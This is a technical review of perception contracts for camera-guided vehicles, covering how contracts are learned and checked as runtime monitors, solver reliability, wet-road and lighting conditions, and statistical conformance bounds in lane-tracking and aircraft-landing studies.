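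If an estimate passes the contract, and the network gave the same estimate for the same position at another modelled speed, acting on it would still preserve the invariant. The paper also states that perception which passes the contract "is the same at different speeds and different road conditions". This is harder to defend, because the contract does not predict what the network would output under other conditions. From the same position, a different image could lead to an estimate of −0.9 m instead of 0.9 m, and the earlier pass would not show whether that estimate was safe. Safety also does not require the estimates to be the same, since a contract normally allows many estimates for each ground truth.

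How much the condition matters depends on the latent variable. It matters little for speed if the network reads one frame at a time, because a sharp still image taken from a given spot looks the same at 2.5 and 3.0 m/s. The network therefore gives the same estimate at both speeds, and the conditional claim describes what the car would actually do there. This would change for a network that reads several frames, because the differences between frames depend on speed. Astorga and colleagues list contracts for sequences of frames as future work. The condition matters more for a wet road, which can change the image as well as the grip.

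The paper promises safety on wet roads, but its lane-tracking model does not include grip. One could add it by letting the car slip sideways by up to s metres per step and requiring that V not rise for any slip within that limit. For the car at 1.2 m, the estimate (0.9, 0.05) would still pass at both ends of the speed range with s = 13 mm, a sideways drift of 26 cm per second. The estimate (0.6, 0) would fail at 2.5 m/s once s exceeded about 1.6 mm. A contract derived from such a model would support the claim about wet roads as far as the car's motion is concerned, but the controller would first need a new safety proof that accounts for slip.

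The guarantee also does not cover speeds outside the modelled range. With the same controller settings, the estimate (0.9, 0.05) stops preserving the invariant at about 8.8 m/s (32 km/h), which is an ordinary speed in town and nearly three times the highest speed in the model.

### What a contract alarm means

A failed check does not necessarily mean that anything is about to go wrong, because passing is sufficient but not necessary for preserving the invariant. The learned formula may be too narrow, as with the car whose heading estimate was 0.14 radians too high. The estimate may also be harmful only at a speed other than the car's current one, as with (0.6, 0) at 2.5 m/s.

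Even an estimate that breaks the invariant at the current speed may do no noticeable harm. The invariant is used to prove safety, and a car can violate it briefly without being in danger. At 3.0 m/s, the estimate (0.6, 0) moves the car outwards by 1.5 mm, and the edge of the lane is still 80 cm away. If the network repeated the estimate, the car would move out by another 0.4 mm in the second step and begin to return in the third, because the steering command, though too weak, still turns it to the left.

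The alarm does establish that the safety proof does not cover the next step. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) treated a failed runtime check the same way before perception contracts existed. Its method derives monitors from a verified model of a physical system, such as a water tank with a controlled inflow. A monitor compares the controller's decisions and the measured states with what the model allows, and the proof applies to the current run only while the two agree. A disagreement means the system is only "potentially unsafe", but the monitor still triggers a fallback action that was verified beforehand. ModelPlex would also detect the skid on ice if the verified model excluded it, because it checks the motion as well as the commands.

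How well such an alarm predicts accidents is an empirical question. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) say an assumption has safety relevance if, among the modelled runs that break it, the share that stay safe is below some small bound. Without this property, the failure of an assumption may be unrelated to danger. They also warn against proving safety under an assumption that almost never holds, such as noise-free measurements, because its monitor will raise alarms nearly all the time. The strict lane-tracking invariant comes close to this problem near the centre line. The relaxed version removes those alarms, but a learned contract can still reject many harmless estimates, so its safety relevance can't be derived from the theorem and would have to be measured.

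Safety engineers classify warnings of this kind as violations of safety performance indicators. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to track these indicators and to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. When the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs repair, but the individual vehicle may have no action to take. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, call such a violation a latent defect in the safety case. They expect violations of low-level claims to be fairly frequent and usually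 harmless, since safety margins and other mechanisms keep them from causing accidents.

A contract alarm fits this description well. The measured quantity is the pair of ground truth and estimate, the contract is the threshold, and the claim is premise 4 of the safety theorem, which requires the network to satisfy the contract in every state that the real system can reach. Premise 4 allows no exceptions, so a single genuine violation in such a state refutes it. Koopman and Kane give the example of an indicator that allows one incident per 100 million km, where one incident alone proves little and engineers have to look at the record of the whole fleet. After a contract alarm, engineers have to enlarge the contract if the estimate was harmless, improve the network, or restrict the conditions under which the car drives.

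An alarm matters even if the car stayed in its lane. In a 2019 text on testing autonomous vehicles, Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a vehicle can pass a test by chance, for instance when a randomised path planner chooses a route that misses a pedestrian the system never detected. The car that halves its distance from the line and drives at 2.5 m/s also passes by chance, because with the same image at 3.0 m/s it would have broken the invariant.

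Ratiu and colleagues mention reducing the vehicle's speed as one way to widen the safety margin. This works for the estimate (0.6, 0), but not for every estimate. Suppose the car is 1.2 m to the right of the line and aligned with it, and the network places it 0.5 m to the left, pointing 0.08 radians to the right. At 3.0 m/s, the controller steers left by 0.005 radians and the car approaches the line. At 2.5 m/s, the controller reacts more strongly to the estimated offset and steers right by 0.010 radians, away from the line. Braking would therefore turn a harmless estimate into one that violates the invariant, although the slower car would have more time before it reached the edge of the lane.

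## How a contract is built, and how it performed as a monitor

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write useful perception contracts by hand, because nobody can predict how a large network's errors vary with position. They wrote a program, Perceptor, that learns contracts from examples. It needs an environment model, a controller, an invariant already proved for perfect perception, and a finite set of images with known ground truth.

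### The synthesis loop

Each image gives a pair consisting of the ground truth and the network's estimate. The optimisation solver Gurobi labels a pair positive if the estimate preserves the invariant at every modelled speed, and negative if it doesn't. The labels therefore record whether each pair is in Γ, as far as the solver can determine.

Two programs, a learner and a solver, now take turns. The learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers, that perfectly separates the positive pairs from the negative ones. The paths that end in "accept" form a candidate contract. The solver searches for a pair that the candidate accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, that pair becomes a new negative example and the learner builds another tree. If it finds none, the candidate becomes the contract.

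The solver's task follows from the definition of a contract. For the lane-tracking car, the formula that must hold for all values of the variables is

PC(d, ψ, d̂, ψ̂) and 2.5 ≤ v ≤ 3.0 and δ = g(d̂, ψ̂, v) imply V(d′, ψ′) ≤ max(V(d, ψ), ρ)

where g is the steering rule, and d′ and ψ′ are the true errors one step later. A counterexample is a set of numbers that satisfies everything before "imply" and violates the inequality after it.

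As an invented example of the loop, suppose the car is 1.2 m to the right of the line and aligned with it, and the learner has four example estimates (d̂, ψ̂) for this state. The estimates (1.0, −0.05), (1.2, 0.02) and (1.3, 0.05) are positive, and (0.3, −0.1) is negative. If the learner places each threshold halfway between the nearest examples, the loop could run as follows.

| Round | Candidate contract | Counterexample |
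|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ̂ ≥ −0.075 | (0.2, −0.04) |
| 2 | d̂ ≥ 0.65 | (1.5, −0.4) |
| 3 | ψ̂ ≥ −0.075 and d̂ ≥ 0.6 | none |

Both counterexamples would make the controller steer right, away from the line. The last candidate has no counterexample, because even its least favourable estimate, (0.6, −0.075) at 3.0 m/s, makes the car steer left by about 0.015 radians. This contract still rejects some harmless estimates, such as (0.5, 0), which would also make the car steer left. The learner did not include that pair because none of its examples required it.

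The loop may also never end. The boundary of Γ is curved and the contract's boundaries are straight, so the solver can keep finding counterexamples closer and closer to the true boundary.

A decision tree that tests one quantity at a time can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes. Perceptor therefore also gives the learner sums and differences of the basic quantities. In the simpler 2D version, the basic quantities are the errors in distance and heading. Upper and lower bounds on these two errors, their sum and their difference can enclose a polygon with up to eight sides, so the paper calls such features octagonal. The 4D version starts from d, ψ, d̂ and ψ̂ separately, which lets the tolerated error change with the car's position.

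### One learned contract in plain words

The one contract that the paper prints in full is the one already mentioned, for a car 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the line and pointing 0.10 to 0.16 radians towards it. With e for the error in distance, d̂ − d, and h for the error in heading, ψ̂ − ψ, it reads:

- If e + h is below 0.163, the pair passes as long as h is below 0.132.
- If e + h is at least 0.163, the pair passes only if e + h is below 0.415 and −d − ψ − ψ̂ is at least 0.859.

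When the car is left of the line, positive errors are dangerous. The estimate then places the car too far right or has it pointing too far right, and either error makes the controller steer further left. The sum e + h measures the total error in this direction, adding metres to radians. While the sum is small, the contract only limits the heading error to 0.132 radians, or 7.6°. Errors in the other direction satisfy the contract however large they are. For example, an estimate that places the car 50 m left of the line would satisfy it, because the controller would steer hard right, which is the correct direction for the next step.

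The condition with 0.859 is less intuitive. It limits the estimated heading by an amount that depends on the true position. Suppose the car points 0.12 radians to the right, and the network gets the heading right but places the car 30 cm too close to the line. The pair passes if the car is actually 1.1 m from the line but fails if it is 0.9 m away. Yet the estimate is harmless in both places, and the relaxed invariant allows more error at 0.9 m. The stricter limit there comes from the particular examples the learner had, so a learned contract may not reflect how much error the car can tolerate.

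A monitor for this model would not need the learned formula. Given the true position and the estimate, it could compute the next value of V for a fine grid of speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s and so test membership in Γ almost directly. The formula has other uses, such as giving engineers a written specification to test the network against, and it would save more computation in a model with many latent variables.

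### How far to trust the solver

Because Gurobi sometimes returned false counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues rechecked the returned pairs with Z3, a solver for logical formulas. If at least one was real, the loop continued. Otherwise, they accepted the contract without a full proof, so they could have missed a real counterexample. They don't report how many contracts they accepted this way.

Z3 checks only the counterexamples that Gurobi finds, so it can't catch the ones Gurobi misses. The *Nonlinear Constraints* page of Gurobi's manual explains how a miss can happen. One of Gurobi's methods replaces a curve with a fixed chain of straight segments before the search begins. In the manual's example, the line y = 2x − 1 touches the curve y = x² only at (1, 1). If the segments meet at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, the approximated curve passes slightly above that point, and the solver reports no solution.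 Perceptor's loop treats that result as meaning that the contract is valid.

Gurobi's older documentation page *FuncNonlinear* lists this fixed approximation as the default. Astorga and colleagues don't state which setting they used. The current manual recommends a different method, which encloses the curve in a region that contains every true solution and refines the region as the search proceeds. This method still accepts violations of up to a millionth by default, and these can add up. In one of the manual's examples, splitting a formula into steps that each stay within the tolerance changes its value from 99.9 to 100.0.

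Errors of this kind matter because the invariant can hold by a small margin. When the car is 1.2 m to the right and pointing 0.1 radians further right, the estimate (0.6, 0) lowers V by less than 0.0001 at 2.8 m/s. An error of 0.001 radians in the solver's arctangent could turn this positive pair into a negative one. The same solver labels the examples and checks the contract, so its errors can affect both.

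As a separate check in 2022, Hsieh and colleagues had inserted their abstractions into C code for the controller and the car's motion and verified the result with CBMC, a program analysis tool. This also covers differences between the formulas and the code, such as a library arctangent function that avoids division by zero. The 2023 paper describes no such step for its contracts. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaced Gurobi with CROWN, a tool that computes an upper bound on how fast V can change across a whole cell of states. If the bound is too high, the method may reject a valid contract, which is safer than accepting an invalid one.

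### Contracts for forty regions of the lane

For the lane-tracking experiments, Astorga and colleagues sampled positions up to 1.2 m from the line and headings up to 15° in a simulator, on roads with two, four or six lanes, in daylight or at dawn. Running LaneNet on the simulated images gave 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 40 regions and learned a separate contract for each. They call a region safe if every training pair in it is positive, and unsafe if at least one is negative. In an unsafe region, the contract has to include only the positive pairs.

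With the relaxed invariant, the unsafe regions are those where the car is far from the line and pointing away from it. LaneNet often fails there, and the controller then drives the car off the road. The authors state that the car is not safe with this network. Premise 4 of the safety theorem does not hold in these regions, so a monitor is most interesting there.

The table shows in how many regions the loop found a contract, with the average time per region in seconds.

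| Speed (m/s) | ρ | Features | Safe regions | Time (s) | Unsafe regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0 | 2D | 18 of 22 | 577 | 13 of 18 | 378 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 4D | 19 of 22 | 1,035 | 12 of 18 | 962 |
| 2.8 | 1.0 | 2D | 30 of 30 | 72 | 8 of 10 | 175 |
| 2.8 | 1.0 | 4D | 26 of 30 | 97 | 7 of 10 | 100 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 2D | 28 of 30 | 252 | 8 of 10 | 664 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 4D | 30 of 30 | 321 | 10 of 10 | 872 |

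According to the paper's text, the 4D search also succeeded in all 30 safe regions at the fixed speed. The results table lists 26 successes, which is consistent with a later comparison in the paper that counts 33 contracts for all 40 regions.

Relaxing the invariant made the search much faster and more successful. With a range of speeds allowed, the search took about three to nine times as long, but the 4D search then found a contract in every region, even though a contract for the whole range has to meet a stricter condition. In the safe regions, any such contract would also have solved the problem at 2.8 m/s, since it is valid at that speed and includes every training pair. Suitable contracts therefore existed in the four cases where the fixed-speed search failed, and the same program found them when solving the harder problem.

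The second system was CropFollow, a small farm robot that drives between rows of crops at 0.2 m/s. It uses ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to estimate its heading and its distance from the middle of the row. The robot has to stay within 38 cm of the middle to avoid hitting the plants, and within 30° of the row's direction because beyond that the camera faces the crops and perception fails. Images from five simulated fields gave 7,733 pairs in 25 regions. The loop found contracts for all 14 safe regions, in under five seconds on average. For the 11 unsafe regions, it found only 4 contracts with the 2D features, but all 11 with the 4D features, in 1,110 seconds on average. The robot's speed is fixed in the model, so this experiment does not test whether a contract remains valid at other speeds, which is the main advantage of using one.

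### The monitoring test

To test the contracts on new images, the authors recorded simulated vehicles driving under the control of their networks. The car made 800 runs of 20 seconds each, and the robot made 400 runs of 10 seconds each. At 20 steps per second, this gave at least 320,000 pairs for the car and more than 80,000 for the robot. For each pair, the authors compared the contract's verdict with a label for whether the estimate preserves the invariant. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the two agreed.

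| System | Invariant | Features | Safe regions | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | strict | 2D | 90.44 | 90.72 |
| Car | strict | 4D | 91.58 | 53.58 |
| Car | relaxed | 2D | 99.91 | 79.59 |
| Car | relaxed | 4D | 99.89 | 88.57 |
| Robot | relaxed | 2D | 100.0 | 83.33 |
| Robot | relaxed | 4D | 100.0 | 99.49 |

Astorga and colleagues call this percentage precision, but they define it as the share of all pairs that the contract classifies correctly, which machine learning researchers usually call accuracy. Precision normally means the share of accepted pairs that are harmless. A valid contract would score 100% on that measure, because everything it accepts belongs to Γ. Its only possible mistake is to reject a harmless estimate. If the contracts were valid and the labels correct, every error in the table would therefore be a false alarm. Since some contracts lacked a full proof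 and the labelling also depends on numerical methods, a few of the errors could be harmful estimates that a contract accepted, but the paper does not break the errors down by type.

Even if all the errors are false alarms, they would be a nuisance. At 20 checks per second, an error rate of 0.11% means one false alarm every 45 seconds on average. In the unsafe regions, the relaxed contracts for the car would raise two to four false alarms per second. The worst result, 53.58%, suggests that the 4D contracts for the strict invariant fitted the training examples too closely. These contracts could enclose the known harmless pairs in more ways, and many new harmless pairs fell outside the boundary.

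The high scores in the safe regions are less impressive than they look, because a monitor that never raised an alarm might also have scored close to 99.9% there. The printed contract covers a region 0.6 m wide and about 3° high, which is consistent with a grid of four columns and ten rows. Every estimate preserves the relaxed invariant when V is at most 0.84, and in the two inner columns V is at most about 0.66. A contract that accepts everything is therefore valid in these 20 regions, which leaves only 10 safe regions where the network could have made a harmful error. Most of the driving probably took place in the inner columns too, because with accurate perception the controller halves the car's distance from the line about every 1.5 seconds. The paper doesn't report what share of the test pairs was negative, which is needed to compare the contracts with a monitor that never raises an alarm.

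The figures for the unsafe regions are more informative, but their labels record only whether an estimate would preserve the invariant in the model of the car's motion. The test did not examine whether alarms came before the car left its lane. The paper also doesn't state whether the relaxed results come from the contracts for 2.8 m/s or from those for the range of speeds. If they come from the contracts for 2.8 m/s, the monitoring test did not cover other speeds.

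Evaluating a contract took 0.003 seconds on average, which is fast enough to fit within the 0.05 seconds between steps. This excludes the time needed to obtain the ground truth, which the simulator supplied.

### Contracts against balls

Astorga and colleagues also compared their contracts with the abstractions that Hsieh and colleagues introduced in 2022, which are balls of harmless estimates around the network's typical estimate. For this comparison, they used the relaxed invariant and the fixed speed of 2.8 m/s, with training images from one road and test images from three.

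| | Contracts, 2D | Contracts, 4D | Abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region (s) | 93.7 | 97.6 | 5.3 |
| Positive training pairs included, safe regions (%) | 100.0 | 99.98 | 94.68 |
| Positive training pairs included, unsafe regions (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.94 |
| Test accuracy, safe regions (%) | 99.90 | 99.89 | 96.44 |
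| Test accuracy, unsafe regions (%) | 96.40 | 96.61 | 56.83 |

The abstractions are almost twenty times faster to compute and always give a result, but in the unsafe regions they leave out about half of the harmless training pairs, and in the worst region they include none. Hsieh and colleagues had explained that this can happen when the network's typical estimate is itself harmful, because then no ball around it is safe and the abstraction for that region is empty. A contract can instead describe an off-centre or irregular set that contains only the harmless estimates.

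The comparison somewhat favours the contracts, because Perceptor's search is designed to include every positive training pair, which was never a goal of the older method. Hsieh and colleagues also found that using more regions improved their results, up to 160 for the lane, whereas this comparison used 40.

In the unsafe regions, the contracts score about 96% in this comparison but only 80 to 89% on the recorded drives. The images in this comparison came from uniformly sampled positions, like the training images, whereas a moving car visits some positions far more often than others, and its perception errors affect which ones. The two tests may also average over the regions differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The lower figures are still more relevant to a monitor on a moving car.

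### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments measured how often an invariant monitor would miss an error that the contract catches. The paper's only evidence on this point is the single image from the three-lane road. Astorga and colleagues leave the comparison with traditional monitoring to future work, and no later study seems to have made it. Miao and colleagues compare a car's driving with and without a method that corrects its estimates, but that doesn't show how the two monitors differ.

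The data for a first estimate already exist, because Astorga and colleagues labelled the same 24,144 pairs once for 2.8 m/s and once for the whole range of speeds. A pair that is positive at 2.8 m/s but negative for the range is an error that would be harmless at the car's current speed but would break the invariant at another. The paper doesn't count these pairs, but it shows where they can be. With the relaxed invariant, each labelling gives 30 safe regions. They must be the same 30, since a region that is safe for the whole range is also safe at 2.8 m/s. Every training pair in these regions is positive under both labellings, so checking the other speeds caught no additional errors there. Any additional errors are confined to the 10 regions where the car is far from the line and pointing away from it.

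Recorded drives could show how often such errors occur on the road. *Approximated Abstract Perception Experiments*, the data repository for the 2022 work, contains simulated runs with the ground truth and the network's estimate at each step. One could count the estimates in these runs that preserve the invariant at the speed driven but would break it at another speed in the range.

The number may well be small for a range as narrow as 2.5 to 3.0 m/s. Suppose a car is 1.2 m to the right of the line and aligned with it, but the network estimates that it points 0.1 radians to the left. At 2.5 m/s, the car steers towards the line if the network places it at least 0.56 m to the right; at 3.0 m/s, the minimum is 0.67 m. Only estimates in the 11 cm between these values are harmless at the lower speed and harmful at the higher one. If the model extended to 8 m/s with the same controller settings,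 the minimum would rise to 1.78 m, and even a correct estimate of the distance would not make up for the error in heading. The contract's advantage should therefore grow with the range of speeds it covers, but the experiments have so far tested a range of only 0.5 m/s.

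## Conditions that change the image as well as the motion

A latent variable can change how a camera-steered car moves under a given command. It can also change the image, and therefore the estimate. A passed contract check covers only the effect on motion, so it offers little assurance about changes in light, rain or snow.

### One estimate, two routes

In the formal model of Astorga and colleagues, the sensor is a function of the whole state of the environment, including its latent variables. With l for the latent variables, p for the ground truth, S for the camera and N for the network, the estimate is

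p̂ = N( S(l, p) )

The latent variables also help determine how the environment moves next. But the contract condition contains neither S nor N, so passing it isn't enough to predict what p̂ would be if l were different.

The angle of the sun changes the image but not the motion, while the weight of the passengers mainly changes the motion. A wet road changes both, because it reduces grip and produces reflections that a network may mistake for lane markings. Speed also affects the image once the car is fast enough, because movement during the exposure can blur nearby markings. In a 10-millisecond exposure, a car moves 3 cm at 3 m/s and 30 cm at 30 m/s.

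Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give an example in which only the image changes. They use the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a neural network estimates the car's position from an image of the scene. They kept the car at one point on a track 1.8 units long and added increasing amounts of noise to the image. The error in the estimated position was 0.01 units without noise and rose to 0.25, 0.46 and 0.58 as the noise increased.

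Weather has comparable effects on object detectors. *Perception Characteristics Distance (2025)* measures the maximum distance at which a detector reliably recognises an object. This distance tends to shrink as visibility worsens, and on rainy nights it changes sharply with small changes to the definition of a reliable detection.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose the lane-tracking car is travelling at 2.8 m/s, 1.2 m to the right of the centre line and pointing 0.1 radians to the right, so V is 1.204. On a dry road, the network outputs 0.9 m and 0.05 radians. On a wet road, a reflection changes the output to 0.3 m and zero radians, and the car may also slip 1 cm outwards in one step.

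| Grip | Image | Estimate | V after one step | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | dry | (0.9, 0.05) | 1.190 | holds |
| 1 cm slip | dry | (0.9, 0.05) | 1.200 | holds |
| full | wet | (0.3, 0) | 1.211 | fails |
| 1 cm slip | wet | (0.3, 0) | 1.221 | fails |

If the environment model included slips of up to 1 cm, passing the check on the dry road would cover the first two rows. The second row describes a wet road that looks dry. A real wet road is more like the last row, where the estimate is different, so the check does not cover it.

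The contract monitor still works in the rain. If it has the car's true position, it will reject the estimate (0.3, 0). But a dry drive on which every estimate passed does not show that the car's perception is good enough for a wet one.

### How far the modelled motion reaches

Even with the estimate held fixed, a passed check covers only the latent values in the environment model. In the lane-tracking experiments, those values included at most speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, and no tyre slip. The wet-road example from Astorga and colleagues therefore describes what a contract could cover if the environment model were richer.

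A richer model also makes the safety proof harder. When the car is 1.2 m from the line and aligned with it, the controller moves it about 2.7 cm closer in one step if the estimate is perfect. A model that allows 2 cm of slip per step leaves a little margin. If it allows 3 cm, V can rise even with a perfect estimate. Engineers would then have to change the controller or weaken the invariant before they could use the safety theorem.

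The training images show only daylight and dawn. A contract learned from them remains valid at night because it depends only on the controller and the car's motion, but there is no evidence that the network satisfies it at night.

The closest the paper comes to testing new surroundings is the comparison that used images of one road to build the contracts and images of three roads to test them. Accuracy in the unsafe regions averaged about 96%, but in the worst region it was only 72% with the 2D features and 81% with the 4D features. These figures measure how well the contracts separate harmless from harmful estimates on other roads, not how often the network's estimates were harmless there.

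### Contracts for a set of conditions

Later work accounts for appearance by requiring the network to conform to the contract across a stated set E of conditions. If E includes fog, the set M(x) of allowed estimates must also contain the estimates the network makes in fog. A wider E therefore requires larger sets M(x), which makes correctness harder to prove.

Someone has to choose which conditions to consider. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the most important factors. The method of Li and colleagues applies to "finitely parameterized environments", in which a few numbers, such as light level and sun angle, describe everything that may vary. Such a list could omit many real conditions, including raindrops on the lens or the shadow of a bridge.

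These models have the opposite gap to the one in the lane-tracking study. Li and colleagues write the system as

ẋ = f( x, o(x, e) )

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and o combines camera and network. The condition e enters only through o. Snow can therefore change the picture of a runway but not the motion of the aircraft. Astorga and colleagues vary the motion and hold the estimate fixed, whereas here the estimates vary and the law of motion stays the same.

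A wet road changes both the image and the motion, so the analysis has to account for both. One could let the motion depend on e as well and require that f(x, g(z), e) stay in the invariant set for every state x in that set, every condition e in E and every estimate z in M(x), where f gives the next state and g is the controller. This would check all four rows of the table above. It would be stricter than necessary, since it also combines the wet image with full grip, but it would be a sound basis for a claim about wet roads. Neither the lane-tracking study nor the landing studies do this.

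### Lyapunov perception contracts

An invariant keeps a vehicle within a region, but an aircraft that is coming in to land also has to get closer to its planned path. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced Lyapunov perception contracts for this purpose. These contracts use a Lyapunov function V, which measures the distance from the desired state like the V of the lane-tracking example. Besides conformance over E, the definition requires V to fall outside a target region for every estimate that M allows:

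∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for every state x and every estimate z in M(x)

The left side is the rate at which V changes. W is zero inside the target region and positive outside it, so V must keep falling until the system reaches that region. This property is called asymptotic stability. The target region plays a similar role to the threshold ρ in the relaxed lane-tracking invariant. Li and colleagues call their contracts a strict generalisation of the earlier ones, but their definition leaves out the latent variables of the motion and the controller's memory, both of which the 2023 definition includes.

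Their algorithm searches for a contract and a suitable set of conditions together:

1. Draw random states and conditions, and run the perception system on the corresponding images.
2. Fit a centre, which is the typical estimate for each state, by regression.
3. Fit a radius for each state, so that a chosen share of the estimates lies within that distance of the centre. The contract is the resulting set of balls.
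4. Divide the states into small cells and check with the bounding tool CROWN that V falls in every cell outside the target, for every estimate in the ball.
5. If the check fails, remove some of the conditions and start again. Always keep one nominal condition, such as normal light without snow, in which the system is expected to work.

In an invented example, a vehicle must get within 0.5 m of a line, and its controller drives it towards the line at a speed proportional to the estimated distance. With all conditions included, the typical estimate is 0.9 times the true distance and the radius is 0.6 m. At a true distance of 0.6 m, the contract allows an estimate of 0.54 − 0.6 = −0.06 m. A negative estimate places the vehicle on the wrong side of the line, so the controller drives it away from the line and the check fails. After the algorithm removes the low-sun conditions, the typical estimate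 is 0.95 times the true distance and the radius is 0.3 m. The smallest estimate allowed at 0.5 m is then 0.175 m, and this minimum increases with distance, so the vehicle always approaches the line and the check succeeds.

The group's earlier study of landing and drone racing, from 2023, used this approach with a different test in step 4. That test computes an outer bound on the states the system could reach at each moment if it received arbitrary estimates from M. If the bound stays inside the permitted region, the algorithm accepts the contract. If the bound lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the initial states into smaller sets, removes conditions and fits a new contract. If the bound lies completely outside at some moment, the algorithm reports those initial states and conditions as a failure case.

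Mitra and colleagues describe this procedure as a way to discover operational design domains. It may not find the largest one, because the 2023 version removes conditions under which the estimates are far from the truth, and the lane-tracking examples showed that a large error can be harmless.

### Light, sun and snow in automated landing

Both landing studies simulate an aircraft approaching a runway at 10 m/s, starting 2.3 km away and 120 m above the ground. A network finds known points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric routine calculates the aircraft's position from them. In the 2023 study, the aircraft had to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as normal, and the sun's angle ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

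The algorithm accepted a contract after 12 rounds, having removed much of the range of light levels below 0.6 and above 1.15. The effect of light level also depended on the sun's angle, so separate limits on the two would not have captured it. In nearly normal light, with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, perception worked reliably in dim light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the lack of ambient light.

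The researchers then simulated landings under both accepted and removed conditions. All 30 landings under accepted conditions met the requirement, and 8 of the 10 under removed conditions violated it. When the researchers widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm reported a failure case, and all 30 simulations of that case failed.

The drone had to fly through a series of gates in varying fog and light. After 23 rounds of removing conditions, the algorithm accepted a region around clear air and bright light. All 20 test flights inside this region succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. The accepted conditions were therefore safer than the removed ones, but the samples are small. Even 30 landings without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

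In 2025, Li and colleagues applied the Lyapunov version to the landing task. Onboard instruments such as gyroscopes measured the aircraft's orientation, so the network only had to estimate position. The target was to come within 3.6 m of the planned path, which corresponds to V ≤ 6.48 (half the square of 3.6). One set of images came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before. The other set came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light levels from 0.6 to 1.0 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4.

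The algorithm found a contract and a matching set of conditions for both kinds of images. These sets were non-convex, so a condition halfway between two accepted ones may be unacceptable. A monitor that checks whether an aircraft is within its design domain would therefore have to evaluate light and sun angle together.

*LARD 2.0 (2026)*, which presents datasets for vision-based landing, notes that research in this area typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describes the operational design domain in detail. Li and colleagues use two sources of images and state their conditions precisely. But the light and snow in the Google Earth views are adjustable effects, and success with them does not show how the network would handle real snowfall.

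### What the sampling bound proves

Sampling can only estimate how often a network conforms to its contract. Let p be the true share of estimates that lie in the contract, for states and conditions drawn from some distribution D, and let p̂ be the share among n independent samples (in this subsection p̂ is a frequency, not an estimate by the network). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the sample looks too good:

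Pr( p̂ − p ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

If this chance is to be at most δ, the number of samples has to be

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500 samples. The 2023 landing study used these values with a target of 90% conformance, so at least 91% of the samples had to lie in the contract. Of the 40,000 samples it took, 92.4% did. Making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 samples, but reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number to about 3.5 million.

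#### Average conformance and whole runs

Even 99% would be a weak result for a system that needs a good estimate at every step. A lane-tracking run of 20 seconds has 400 steps. If contract violations occurred independently, the chance of a run without any would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. But successive images are similar, so violations come in clusters. An average of 99% could mean four violations in every run, or none in 99% of runs and a violation at every step in the remaining 1%.

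If violations are independent, about 99.9975% of the estimates would have to conform for 99% of runs to be free of violations. This close to 100%, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary. A simpler calculation shows that about 276,000 independent samples without a violation would support the 99.9975% figure with 99.9% confidence. The contracts in the 2023 study fall far short of that conformance rate.

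A violation need not lead to an accident, however. The 30 successful landings all met the requirement, although only 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates lay in the contract, an average of nearly 14 violations per landing. One landing left the region that the algorithm had computed as reachable, which could not have happened if every estimate had been in the contract. The landings are good news about the system, but they did not satisfy the assumption on which the proof depends.

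The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' statement that their algorithm outputs a Lyapunov perception contract. By their definition, such a contract must contain the network's estimate in every state and condition, but the sampling result concerns only an average. The stability check proves only that the aircraft approaches its path if all estimates stay within the balls.

#### Fitting and testing on the same samples

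Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling. The algorithm fits the centre and radius to the samples and then counts how many of those same samples lie inside, which can overstate how many new estimates the contract will contain. In an extreme case, a very flexible regression could pass exactly through every sampled estimate. A radius of zero would then give 100% conformance on the samples, although the contract might contain hardly any new estimates.

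With a simple regression and 40,000 samples, the effect is probably small, but Hoeffding's inequality alone does not prove the stated bound. Removing conditions adds a second bias, because if the algorithm drops the conditions that look worst in the data, some of those that remain will look good partly by luck.

Both problems can be fixed by drawing another 34,500 independent samples after the contract and the conditions are final, and measuring conformance again. The inequality then holds regardless of how the contract was made. The 30 landings are also new data, with 98.6% conformance, but estimates from the same landing are not independent of each other. If each landing counts as a single observation, the inequality guarantees only about 76% conformance at 95% confidence.

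A contract can also hold on average but fail often in one condition. If the 1% of violations all occur in low sun, the contract may be useless there. Testing each condition separately, with ten levels each of light and sun angle, would take about 3.5 million samples across 100 combinations. Five factors with ten levels each would take about 3.5 billion.

### When deployment differs from the test

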